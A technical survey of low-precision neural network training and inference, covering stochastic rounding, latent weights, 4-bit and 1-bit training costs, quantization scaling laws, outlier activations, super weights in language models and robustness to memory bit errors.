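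The update u is proportional to the learning rate α, so the squared rounding error is also roughly proportional to α. In ordinary gradient descent, the squared noise is proportional to α². Progress per step is proportional to α in both cases. A lower learning rate therefore reduces the squared noise in ordinary gradient descent relative to progress, but leaves the ratio of squared rounding error to progress roughly unchanged.

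Li and colleagues turned this into a bound for convex losses that curve upwards by at least μ in every direction. After T steps with a suitably falling learning rate, the loss at the average of all the weights visited exceeds the minimum by at most

(1 + ln(T + 1)) × G²/(2μT) + √d × Δ × G/2

Here d is the number of weights, and G is an upper limit on the typical length of the gradient, unrelated to the amplification G of earlier sections. As training continues, the first term goes to zero but the second remains. Each extra bit halves Δ and therefore the second term. The formula gives an upper limit, so a network may do better.

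With latent weights, the first term stays the same and the second becomes R × L₂ × √d × Δ/2, where R is the width of the region that contains the weights and L₂ measures how quickly the curvature of the loss changes. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so L₂ is zero and the floor disappears. The slope of a quadratic loss is a linear function of the weights, so if the rounding errors average zero, the errors they cause in the slope do too. Those errors tend to cancel as the latent weights add up many slopes. Near the end of training, a network's loss often looks roughly quadratic over short distances, which is why Li and colleagues expected latent weights to do better there.

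### Why a lower learning rate helps only with latent weights

Engineers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle into a minimum. Li and colleagues used a problem with a single weight to show why this fails with stochastic rounding.

Suppose a weight restricted to whole numbers is at 0 and the loss is lower to the right. Batches contain different examples, so 60% of them push the weight right and 40% push it left, always by α. With stochastic rounding, each batch moves the weight to 1 with probability 0.6α and to −1 with probability 0.4α. With a latent weight, the pushes add up, and the rounded weight changes only when the latent weight reaches 0.5 or −0.5.

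| Learning rate | Stochastic rounding: chance of a jump per step | Stochastic rounding: jumps in the right direction | Latent weight: first change in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 60% | all but about one in 600 million |

With stochastic rounding, lowering the learning rate makes the jumps rarer but no better. A latent weight, by contrast, needs a net 5 updates in one direction at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one, so lowering the rate makes it average over many more batches before the quantized weight changes.

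Li and colleagues proved a general version that does not require a convex loss. As the learning rate approaches zero, the share of time stochastic rounding spends at each grid point approaches a fixed distribution. Every point, including bad ones, has a positive share, and the time needed to reach this distribution grows without limit. In a simulation with three valleys of different depths, they ran each method for a million steps at several learning rates between 1 and 0.001. As the rate fell, the rounded weight concentrated on the deepest valley with latent weights but stayed widely spread with stochastic rounding.

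The analysis also suggests larger batches as a partial remedy, because averaging the gradient over more examples reduces its noise, so more of the jumps go in the right direction.

### How large the difference is in real networks

Li and colleagues trained image networks with binary weights in the convolutional layers and full-precision weights in the fully connected layers. The table shows the test errors. Batches contained 128 images, except in the large-batch row, where they contained 512 for ImageNet and 1,024 for the other datasets.

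| Training method | VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.97% | 8.10% | 33.98% | 36.04% |
| Latent weights | 10.36% | 8.83% | 35.34% | 52.11% |
| Stochastic rounding, large batches | 16.95% | 19.84% | 50.79% | 77.68% |
| Stochastic rounding | 23.33% | 26.49% | 58.06% | 88.86% |
| Plain rounding | 23.99% | 33.56% | 68.39% | 91.07% |

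The methods rank as the theory predicts in every column. Even with latent weights, binarized networks lost between 0.7 and 2.4 points on the two smaller datasets and 16 points on ImageNet. Larger batches improved stochastic rounding in every case, but it stayed far behind.

The researchers also counted how many weights in one CIFAR-10 network had changed sign since the start of training. Random reassignment would change 50%. With stochastic rounding, the share rose to nearly 40%, while with latent-weight training it never exceeded 20%. With plain rounding, no weight in the convolutional layers changed, but the network still classified 78% of the test images correctly, presumably because its full-precision layers learned to use the random convolutional filters.

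Binary training is slow partly because of the settings used. The original BinaryConnect training took 500 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.003. Li and colleagues raised the rate to 0.01 and reached the same performance within 160 epochs.

Accuracy also depends on the starting weights and the quantizer. Dockhorn and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with BinaryConnect. With binary weights, the network reached 87.5% accuracy from a random start and 90.3% when it started from a trained full-precision network, which itself reached 92.0%. With ternary weights (−1, 0 and 1), training from a random start reached only 27.1%. A quantizer that gradually pulled the weights towards these values raised this to 84.1%. In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, however, the gradual and abrupt quantizers gave almost the same accuracy with binary weights. The 27.1% result therefore reflects that particular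 set-up more than the capacity of ternary networks.

### Rounded weights that never settle

The bound for quadratic losses applies to the latent weights, but the finished network uses the rounded ones, which can keep changing after the latent weights have almost stopped. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single latent weight θ, which the network rounds to the nearest whole number. The loss is (θ − ¼)², and training computes its slope at the rounded weight. The table shows what happens with a learning rate of 0.1.

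| Step | Latent weight | Rounded weight | Slope | Change in latent weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.15 | 9/16 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.15 | 9/16 |

The cycle repeats forever, with an average loss of ¼ × 9/16 + ¾ × 1/16 = 3/16, although a constant weight of 0 would give 1/16. With a learning rate of 0.01, the latent weight moves only between 0.485 and 0.50, but the rounded weight goes through the same cycle, so the average loss is still 3/16.

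The latent weight in this example stays near 0.5, the border between rounding down and rounding up, instead of approaching the minimum at 0.25. Because the loss is quadratic, this seems to contradict the result of Li and colleagues. They stated their result for both plain and stochastic rounding of the latent weights, but their proof assumes that the rounding errors average to zero, which plain rounding does not guarantee and which is not true in this example.

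Stochastic rounding of the latent weight would make the proof valid but would not eliminate the loss. A latent weight of ¼ would round to 1 a quarter of the time and to 0 otherwise. The average update would then be zero, so the latent weight could settle at the true minimum, in line with the theorem, but the rounded weight would still have an average loss of 3/16.

An engineer could stop training at a step where the rounded weight is 0, its best value, which happens at three steps out of four. This is impractical with many weights, because if 20 weights oscillated independently in this way, all of them would be at their best values only 0.3% of the time.

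Long, Yin and Xin (2020), in *Recurrence of Optimum for Training Weight and Activation Quantized Networks*, proved that such oscillation also occurs in a network with one hidden layer, binary activations and binary or ternary weights. This "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same shape with full-precision weights. The student's binary weights never settle unless the teacher's weights lie on the quantization grid. If the teacher's weights are close enough to the grid, both binary and ternary students repeatedly return to the best quantized weights.

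Otherwise, training may never reach the best weights. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher has the weights (0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.96), and each of the student's weights can be ½ or −½. The best choice is ½ for all four. But during training, each of the first three weights spends one step in three at −½, and with certain starting values they take turns, so one of them is always wrong. The loss is proportional to the angle between the student's and the teacher's weights. That angle stays at 56° when 43° is possible, which makes the loss 29% higher than necessary.

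These examples prove that an error floor can exist. Whether it matters in a large language model depends on how many weights are near a rounding boundary and how much those weights affect the loss, and only experiments can determine this.

### What 4-bit pretraining costs

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the outputs and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients of the loss. Quantization-aware training (QAT) usually quantizes only the forward pass. To make training itself more efficient, engineers also have to quantize the backward pass, which accounts for about two thirds of the computation in each step.

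Kim and colleagues trained a language model with 430 million weights, excluding token embeddings, on 12.8 billion tokens. They used NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scale, and combined several methods for each pass.

| Forward pass | Backward pass | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 3.245 | |
| 16 bits | 4 bits, rotation and stochastic rounding | 3.255 | 0.32% |
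| 16 bits | 4 bits, stochastic rounding only | 3.268 | 0.72% |
| 4 bits, scales for 16 numbers | 16 bits | 3.275 | 0.94% |
| 4 bits, scales for 16 × 16 weights | 16 bits | 3.284 | 1.22% |
| 4 bits, scales for 16 numbers | 4 bits, rotation and unbiased rescaling | 3.280 | 1.07% |
| 4 bits, scales for 16 × 16 weights | 4 bits, stochastic rounding only | 3.300 | 1.69% |

The rotations mix the numbers at random before rounding, so a few large ones do not determine the scale. The best recipe with 4 bits in both passes raised the loss by 0.035, which means the probability the model gives to the correct next token is typically about 3.4% lower. Most of the increase came from rounding in the forward pass, which alone raised the loss by at least 0.030, compared with 0.010 to 0.023 for the backward pass.

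### A scaling law with a lasting error

Researchers use scaling laws to predict the loss of a large model from smaller ones. Kim and colleagues propose the law

L = (A(ρ_N N)^−α + B(ρ_D D)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

- N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constants A, B, α, β and γ describe how the loss falls as both increase, and come from 16-bit runs. In this formula α is an exponent, not a learning rate.
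- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Some of it is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable.
- ρ_N represents lost capacity. At ρ_N = 0.9, a quantized model with 100 million weights has the capacity of a 16-bit model with 90 million.
- ρ_D represents slower learning, as if the model had seen only that fraction of its training tokens.
- ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from the forward and backward passes, which do not depend on N or D.

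The lasting terms come from a bound on how far training stays above the best loss the quantized network could reach. The bound has one part that falls as 1/√T, one that depends on the distance between the latent and rounded weights, and one that depends on any systematic error in the slopes. The last two need not shrink with more training. Because the bound assumes a convex loss, it gives a reason to include the terms but does not prove that they are necessary for real networks.

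The table gives the values from a fit to models with 280 to 640 million weights.

| Quantity | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_N | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| ρ_D | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ε_f | 0.0021 | 0.0151 |
| ε_b | 0.0004 | 0.0076 with the two better methods, 0.0215 with stochastic rounding only |

With these values, the law gives a loss of 3.245 for the 16-bit model with 430 million weights and 3.281 for the best 4-bit version, close to the measured 3.280. Both runs were used to fit the law, so this agreement only checks the arithmetic. Lost capacity accounts for 0.013 of the 0.036 penalty and the two lasting errors for 0.023. Slower learning adds nothing, since ρ_D is 1.

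### Can a larger model make up for the whole penalty?

Most earlier laws have no lasting error. The Quartet law of Castro and colleagues, for example, is the same formula without ε_f and ε_b, so its penalty shrinks towards zero as N and D grow.

The difference is small for small models. According to the law fitted by Kim and colleagues, the 4-bit model with 430 million weights would match the 16-bit one if it trained on 22% more tokens. With 100 times as many weights and tokens, the 4-bit model would need nearly 8 times as many tokens as the 16-bit one, because the 16-bit loss would be so close to E that the lasting error is hard to make up. Without a lasting error, it would still need only about 22% more.

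The evidence for the lasting error is encouraging but limited. Kim and colleagues fitted both laws to smaller models and used them to predict the losses of larger ones. On 84 published runs with 30 to 200 million weights, the typical prediction error for the largest models was 0.013 with the Quartet law and 0.004 with the new one. The advantage was much smaller on their own 375 runs, where the errors were 0.0029 and 0.0023.

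Of the two lasting terms, the forward error floor ε_f has stronger support than the backward one, ε_b. Removing ε_f made the predictions worse in all four tests, by far the most for the largest of the published models. Removing ε_b made them clearly worse in only one test, and made them better on the published runs with the most training tokens.

None of the tests extrapolated very far. The largest step in model size was from 100 to 200 million weights in the published runs and from 640 to 910 million in the new ones. Over such small increases, it is hard to tell whether the penalty shrinks very slowly or not at all.

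A more decisive test would be to train pairs of 16-bit and 4-bit models while increasing N and D together over a much wider range. At 100 times the size and data of the 430-million-parameter model, the law of Kim and colleagues predicts a gap of 0.024, but the gap should shrink to about 0.004 if the whole 0.035 penalty came from lost capacity or slower learning. The 4-bit runs would need their own learning rates, because a badly chosen rate could produce a gap that looks like an error floor. Kim and colleagues tuned the rate at 16 bits and used it for every format.

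If the lasting error is real, the best precision rises with the training budget. Kim and colleagues assumed that training runs 1.8 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16, and 3 times as fast in 4 bits. With those speeds, the forward pass should switch from 4 to 8 bits at a budget of about 10²⁰ operations, only three times as many as the 430-million-weight run used. The backward pass should make the same switch at about 5 × 10²² operations. If quantization only reduced the effective number of weights, the best precision would be the same for every budget.

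Different blocks of a model can also use different precisions. When half of the blocks used 4 bits in the backward pass and half used 8, the penalty was 33% of the full 4-bit penalty if the first and last blocks used 8 bits, and 71% if the middle blocks did. In the forward pass, the choice of blocks hardly mattered.

### When to switch to QAT

Quantization-aware training (QAT) produces a model that needs fewer resources to run, but it does not reduce the resources needed for training. Training usually starts at full precision and then switches to QAT. The QAT phase must be long enough for the network to adapt to its rounded weights, but extending it further wastes tokens that would have improved the network more at full precision, where the gradients are more accurate.

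An earlier study had recommended spending 10% of training on QAT. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, found that the best share instead grows with the length of training. They trained language models with 86 million to 2.2 billion weights, quantizing the weights to 1, 2, 4 or 6 bits. The best share f depends mainly on the number of training tokens divided by the size of the quantized model in bytes, S:

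f = exp(−6.73/ln S)

For example, a 4-bit model with a billion weights takes up half a billion bytes. With 20 billion training tokens, S is 40 and f is exp(−6.73/3.69), or 16%. The table gives the formula's results for longer training and for 1-bit weights.

| Training tokens | Best share of QAT, 4 bits | Best share of QAT, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16% | 27% |
| 200 billion | 33% | 40% |
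| 2 trillion | 44% | 50% |

The formula missed the best measured share by about 9 percentage points on average, so its estimates are rough guides. Choosing the wrong share matters less at higher precision. According to the scaling law that Dremov and colleagues fitted to 757 runs, using a 10% share for every training length can waste about half of all tokens at 1 bit, but few at 6 bits.

They also changed the learning rate schedule. Normally the full-precision phase ends with a very low rate, and QAT then raises it again. The rounding that follows wipes out most of the small final updates. Starting QAT before the rate falls, and lowering it only once, at the end, reduced the tokens needed by between 2% and 14% in the 4-bit experiments. It also helped at 6 bits, but not consistently at 1 or 2 bits.

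The law of Dremov and colleagues includes an error that remains however long QAT runs. It equals 0.43 × 2^(−1.41b), where b is the number of bits, which gives 0.16 at 1 bit, 0.06 at 2 bits and 0.009 at 4 bits. The researchers built this term into the formula, so its presence is not independent evidence of a floor. A floor is also hard to identify from their fit, because another part of the penalty shrinks so slowly that halving it would take about 9,000 times as many QAT tokens.

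In 2025, another group proposed a third kind of law for QAT, in which the penalty grows with the number of training tokens. Dremov and colleagues rejected this form because it implies that the loss eventually rises without limit, though it may still fit the range of the original experiments.

Dremov and colleagues found that when a model has to fit into a fixed amount of memory, the best precision falls as the training budget rises. Using fewer bits per weight leaves room for more weights, which are useful when the training budget is large. Kim and colleagues' result only seems to contradict this, because they set no limit on memory, so a model with a large training budget can have more weights without reducing their precision.

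### What 1-bit training costs

Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, tested how far this exchange of bits for weights can go. They placed the allowed weight values at the centres of clusters in the trained weights instead of on an even grid. In their scaling law, a weight with P bits counts as 1 − exp(−P/3.32) of an ordinary weight. Including the shared scales, their 1-bit format uses 1.25 bits per weight, so each weight counts as 0.31 of an ordinary one. Their 4-bit format uses 4.25 bits per weight, so each counts as 0.72. Going from 4 bits to 1 therefore loses a little over half of the capacity per weight but saves 71% of the memory.

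They then trained three models that need about the same memory. The row for training computation is calculated on the assumption that all three were trained on the same 150 billion tokens.

| | 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 12 billion weights, 4 bits | 31 billion weights, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weights by the law | 4.0 billion | 8.7 billion | 9.7 billion |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
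| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval Instruct) | 26.2% | 36.0% | 42.7% |
| Tokens per second for one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |
| Training computation | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Both quantized models are much better than the 16-bit one. Going from 4 bits to 1 brings a clear gain only in programming, takes more than twice the training computation, and produces a slower model. The comparison is fair when memory is the main limit, but someone with a fixed training budget would also want to see the smaller models trained for longer, which Maskey and colleagues did not do.

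Training at 1 bit is also less stable. On an ordinary two-value grid, the calculations often broke down early in training unless the researchers subtracted the average weight before rounding. The clustered values did not need this correction. In all cases, the first 1,000 steps ran without quantization, because the weights change too quickly at the start.

### Whether the optimizer matters

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The most common one for language models, AdamW, adjusts each weight's step separately. Newer ones such as Muon and Shampoo use relations between the weights of a matrix.

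Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, compared six optimizers on language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights. They trained each model once at 16 bits and once with QAT using 4-bit weights and activations. The table shows the largest model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. They trained that model with only three of the optimizers.

| Optimizer | 16 bits | 4-bit QAT | Loss in points |
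|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.93% | 66.82% | 1.11 |
| Muon | 69.19% | 67.08% | 2.11 |
| Shampoo | 68.16% | 67.34% | 0.82 |

Muon was best at 16 bits but lost the most accuracy from quantization. Shampoo lost the least at the three largest model sizes, and either AdamW or another optimizer, SOAP, lost the least at the three smaller ones. The final accuracies with QAT are within about half a point of each other, so the choice of optimizer matters little here. Vlassis and colleagues reused the best learning rates from 16-bit training, and separate tuning might change the order.

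The choice of optimizer mattered far more when the models were quantized only after training. The researchers trained the models to the same loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits with a simple method. The largest model's accuracy was 63.9% with Shampoo and 62.5% with AdamW, but only 47.8% with Muon. Quantization-aware training (QAT) removed most of this difference. Tracing the error through the layers of a smaller model showed that linear layers trained with Muon most strongly amplified the errors they received from earlier layers.

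## Where tolerance fails: outlier activations, critical weights and bit errors

A network tolerates noisy weights largely because independent errors tend to cancel. In a sum of 10,000 products of size 1, each with an independent error of about 10%, the errors typically total 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. If all the errors push the sum the same way, they total 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. This applies to errors in either the weights or the inputs, because a 10% change in either factor changes the product by 10%. Adversarial inputs, covered in a later section, exploit errors that add up in this way.

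Random errors almost never line up like that, but they cancel well only if no single term dominates. If one of the products has size 1,000 instead of 1, a 10% error in it changes the sum by 100, ten times the typical combined error of all the others. Large language models contain dominant terms like this, so a model that can withstand millions of random errors can still fail because of a single error in one of these terms.

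### Outlier features

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) rounded the weights and activations of language models to 8 bits. They found that in larger models, the same few channels (positions in the hidden state) held values up to 20 times as large as the others. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. A model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 150,000 outlier values per text, all in six channels.

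Setting these values to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random values raised it by about 0.1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Outliers also increase the rounding error of all the other activations. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured activations in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. In one layer, a single channel reaches about 6, while the channels around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The table shows how few points of an evenly spaced grid fall within the range of those channels when the grid has to cover the outlier.

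| Bits | Step with the outlier | Values left for ordinary channels | Values available without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.047 | 9 | 255 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1 | 15 |

At 4 bits, every activation below 0.43 becomes zero, so rounding erases all the ordinary channels.

Dettmers and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding with one scale per matrix raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-weight model from 12.45 to 19.08, making it worse than the rounded 6.7-billion-weight model, at 14.59. The perplexity of the smallest model, with 125 million weights, rose even more, from 25.65 to 87.76, so the damage did not simply grow with model size.

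### How large activations become

The largest activation varies widely between recent models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 open models and training checkpoints on the same 5,000 texts. The maximum was between about 100 and 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 models and about 700,000 in the Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights. In one layer of that Gemma model, 99% of the activations were below about 600. An 8-bit grid with a single step size for the whole layer would need a step of about 5,500, which would round all of those activations to zero.

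The number of weights in a model does not reliably predict its maximum activation. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is almost as large, reached only 1,512. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its blocks for each token, and other models of this kind also had low maxima. The maximum can also grow with training. In Ling-mini, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

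Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, influences the peak of a massive activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the peak is inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. This effect is small compared with the differences between model families.

Changing the architecture can do more. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the normalization layers from each block, scaled down the block's contribution to the residual sum, and controlled the attention scores in another way. In a 125-million-weight model trained with this design and the SOAP optimizer, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4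 with the standard design and the Adam optimizer. At 1.2 billion weights, the new and standard blocks reached the same perplexity at full precision, so a model of that size does not seem to need large outliers to perform well.

Other changes to the architecture have failed to remove the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million weights that had a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outliers formed again inside that channel, and pressure to keep it sparse made them larger. The paper presents this as evidence that the outliers serve a useful function. This is compatible with the results of He and colleagues, since a different design may serve the same function without extreme values.

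### Super weights

A single weight can cause a very large activation. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set weights in Llama-7B to zero and measured the model's average accuracy on seven tests.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 of the largest other weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
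| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation. Their product dominates the weighted sum, which produces an extremely large activation. Residual connections carry this activation through all later layers at almost exactly the same size and in the same channel, whatever the input. Removing the super weight reduced the activation by 75%.

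Restoring the large activation recovered only about 43% of the lost accuracy (last row of the table), so the weight must also matter through its effect on other tokens. Without the super weight, the model gave too much probability to common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at only 9.0%.

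Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that some amplification slightly improved accuracy. A 10% error in a super weight is therefore probably much less harmful than removing the weight or clipping it to a small fraction of its size. This helps explain how a model can pass a test with multiplicative noise and still depend on a single weight.

Recent measurements confirm the effect in some models but not in others. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the known super weights from two OLMo models. This multiplied perplexity by 3,663 in the model with 1 billion weights and by about 4,400 in the one with 7 billion. In the smaller model, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes for all 1,000 texts tested, so the effect does not depend on a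 particular input. Removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect in five other models, though those models may still have critical weights elsewhere.

The measured damage depends on the test. The perplexity of the larger OLMo model rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can apparently still rank four given answers when it can no longer write sensible text.

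Mixture-of-experts models may depend less on single weights. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) removed the candidate super weights from several of these models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. The test set was small, and Wesel's explanation, that training spreads the work over many experts, is a hypothesis.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva et al. (2021) found a similar weakness in older language models. Setting 48 outlier weights in the normalization layers of RoBERTa to zero raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while doing the same to 48 random ones raised it to 2.00. In BERT-base, disabling two outlier channels after fine-tuning lowered scores on individual language tasks by up to 44 points. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by less than 3 points on every task, because the remaining weights could adapt during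 fine-tuning.

### Remedies for outliers

One remedy is to use more scales, so that a large value coarsens the grid for fewer others. Dettmers and colleagues gave each token's activations and each unit's weights a separate scale. Outliers in one token then no longer coarsen the grid for other tokens, but they still coarsen it for the ordinary activations of their own token, and almost every token has outliers.

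A separate scale for each activation channel would solve that problem, but it does not fit the hardware well, because a weighted sum adds products from all the channels and a chip cannot apply a different scale to each product after adding them. SmoothQuant instead moves part of each channel's scale into the weights. If an activation is 6 and its weight is 0.1, dividing the activation by 10 and multiplying the weight by 10 gives 0.6 and 1.0. The product is still 0.6, but the activations are easier to round and the weights are harder to round.

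Another remedy is to keep the few large values in high precision. Dettmers and colleagues calculated the products for the outlier channels in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits. The table shows perplexities for two model sizes.

| Method | 6.7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8 bits, one scale per matrix | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8 bits, separate scales for tokens and units | 14.13 | 16.48 |
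| The same, with outlier channels in 16 bits | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Only about 0.1% of the values needed 16 bits. Keeping these outliers in 16 bits preserves them and lets the grid for the other values cover only their range. Handling them separately can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion weights.

Protecting a super weight may also require protecting its neighbours. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) studied a compression method that represents weights in blocks of eight. The method raised Llama-2-7B's loss by 0.067, of which 0.020 came from a single column containing a super weight. It reproduced the super weight but introduced small errors into the near-zero weights beside it, and the network's largest activation multiplied those errors. Storing four such columns at 16-bit precision adds only about 0.00003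 bits per weight on average.

The third remedy, rotation, spreads a large value over many channels. A rotation matrix Q has the property that Q times its transpose Qᵀ is the identity matrix, so

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where X contains the activations and W the weights. For two channels, the simplest version replaces a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The activations (6, 0.2) become (4.384, 4.101), and the weights (0.1, 0.5) become (0.424, −0.283). The weighted sum is 0.70 both before and after.

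The benefit of rotation appears with more channels. Suppose one of 1,024 channels holds a 6 and the others typically hold 0.1. After a full rotation, the 6 contributes 6/√1,024 = 0.19 to every channel, and the largest activation falls to about 0.5. The step of a 4-bit grid shrinks from 0.86 to about 0.07, so the typical rounding error is about 0.02. Without the rotation, the ordinary activations would all round to zero, typically an error of 0.1. A rotation preserves every weighted sum exactly before rounding, but the computer has to rotate the activations each time the model runs.

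### Longer training and post-training quantization

Post-training quantization (PTQ) can do more damage to a model that has trained on more data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) models the increase in loss as proportional to

D^γ_D / N^γ_N

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, and both exponents are positive. For a model of fixed size, more tokens mean a larger increase. The pattern held for plain rounding and for two more sophisticated methods, GPTQ and AWQ, though with somewhat different constants. It also persisted in a 30-million-weight model when the experimenters changed the learning rate schedule.

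The quantized model can improve even while the penalty grows. For example, if extra training lowers the full-precision loss from 2.50 to 2.40 and the quantized loss from 2.60 to 2.58, the penalty grows from 0.10 to 0.18. But the benefit of additional data shrinks as training continues, while the penalty in this formula keeps growing. If the formula continues to hold, more training data must eventually make the quantized model worse.

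Later work suggests that the amount of data is not the only cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* examined models whose learning rate stays constant for most of training and then falls, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the lower rate from that of more data. In SmolLM3, quantization error rose sharply as the rate fell. The OpenSci models showed the same rise, even though they had trained on very different numbers of tokens.

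The lower rate may not be the direct cause. The final small updates may improve the full-precision model in ways that rounding erases, which would widen the gap without harming the quantized model. SmolLM3's error also changed in the training stages after pretraining. An engineer who plans to use PTQ should therefore test the finished model, since results from an earlier checkpoint may be too optimistic.

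### Bit errors in memory

A memory fault can change a stored weight far more than rounding does. In the usual 8-bit format, the lowest bit counts for 1 grid step, the next for 2, and so on up to 64, while the highest bit counts for −128. If the highest bit of a stored 5 flips, the value becomes −123.

If each bit flips with a probability of 1%, the mean squared error of a weight is approximately

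0.01 × (1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128²) = 218

The root-mean-square error is the square root of this, about 15 steps, or 51 times the 0.29 steps from rounding. It comes from rare, large changes, since 92% of the weights have no flipped bits.

Engineers may accept bit errors to save energy, because lowering a memory chip's supply voltage reduces its power consumption but makes bit errors exponentially more common. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues point out in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) that ordinary error-correcting codes cannot repair two errors in the same 64-bit word. At an error rate of 1%, 13.5% of words contain two or more errors.

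Stutz and colleagues therefore trained networks with bit errors in their stored weights, in addition to clipping the weights. They drew the error patterns at random so that the networks would not depend on one fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, this allowed a chip to use about 20% less energy with 8-bit weights, and the networks lost less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. With 4-bit weights, the chip used about 30% less energy and the networks lost less than 2 points. The margin-based loss described earlier is also meant to make networks tolerate bit errors, but it doesn't require flipping bits during training.

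Average results under random errors can hide rare, severe failures. Liu and Chen flipped each bit of OPT-125M's 8-bit weights with a probability of 0.03% in each of 500 trials. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. At that failure rate, a test of only five trials would show no failures 77% of the time.

They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models. The last column gives the highest perplexity after a rotation had spread out the influence of the outlier channels.

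| Model | Flipped bits per trial | Failed trials | Highest perplexity | Highest with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

Llama-2-7B survived 15.5 million random bit flips in 999 of 1,000 trials. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, had a failure rate 34 times as high. The first three models failed too few times to rank them by failure rate.

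Liu and Chen traced failures in OPT-125M to single flipped bits that could ruin the model without any of the other errors. The affected weights all multiplied the outlier channel, whose activations were about 6. A weight error Δw changes a weighted sum by x × Δw, where x is the activation, so the same error changes the sum at least 30 times as much in that channel as in one with activations below 0.2.

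If each failure of Qwen2.5-7B came from a single flipped bit, a failure rate of 3.4% at a flip probability of 0.03% would imply that only roughly 115 of the 52 billion bits storing its weights are fatal. Liu and Chen did not show that all the failures in that model had this cause.

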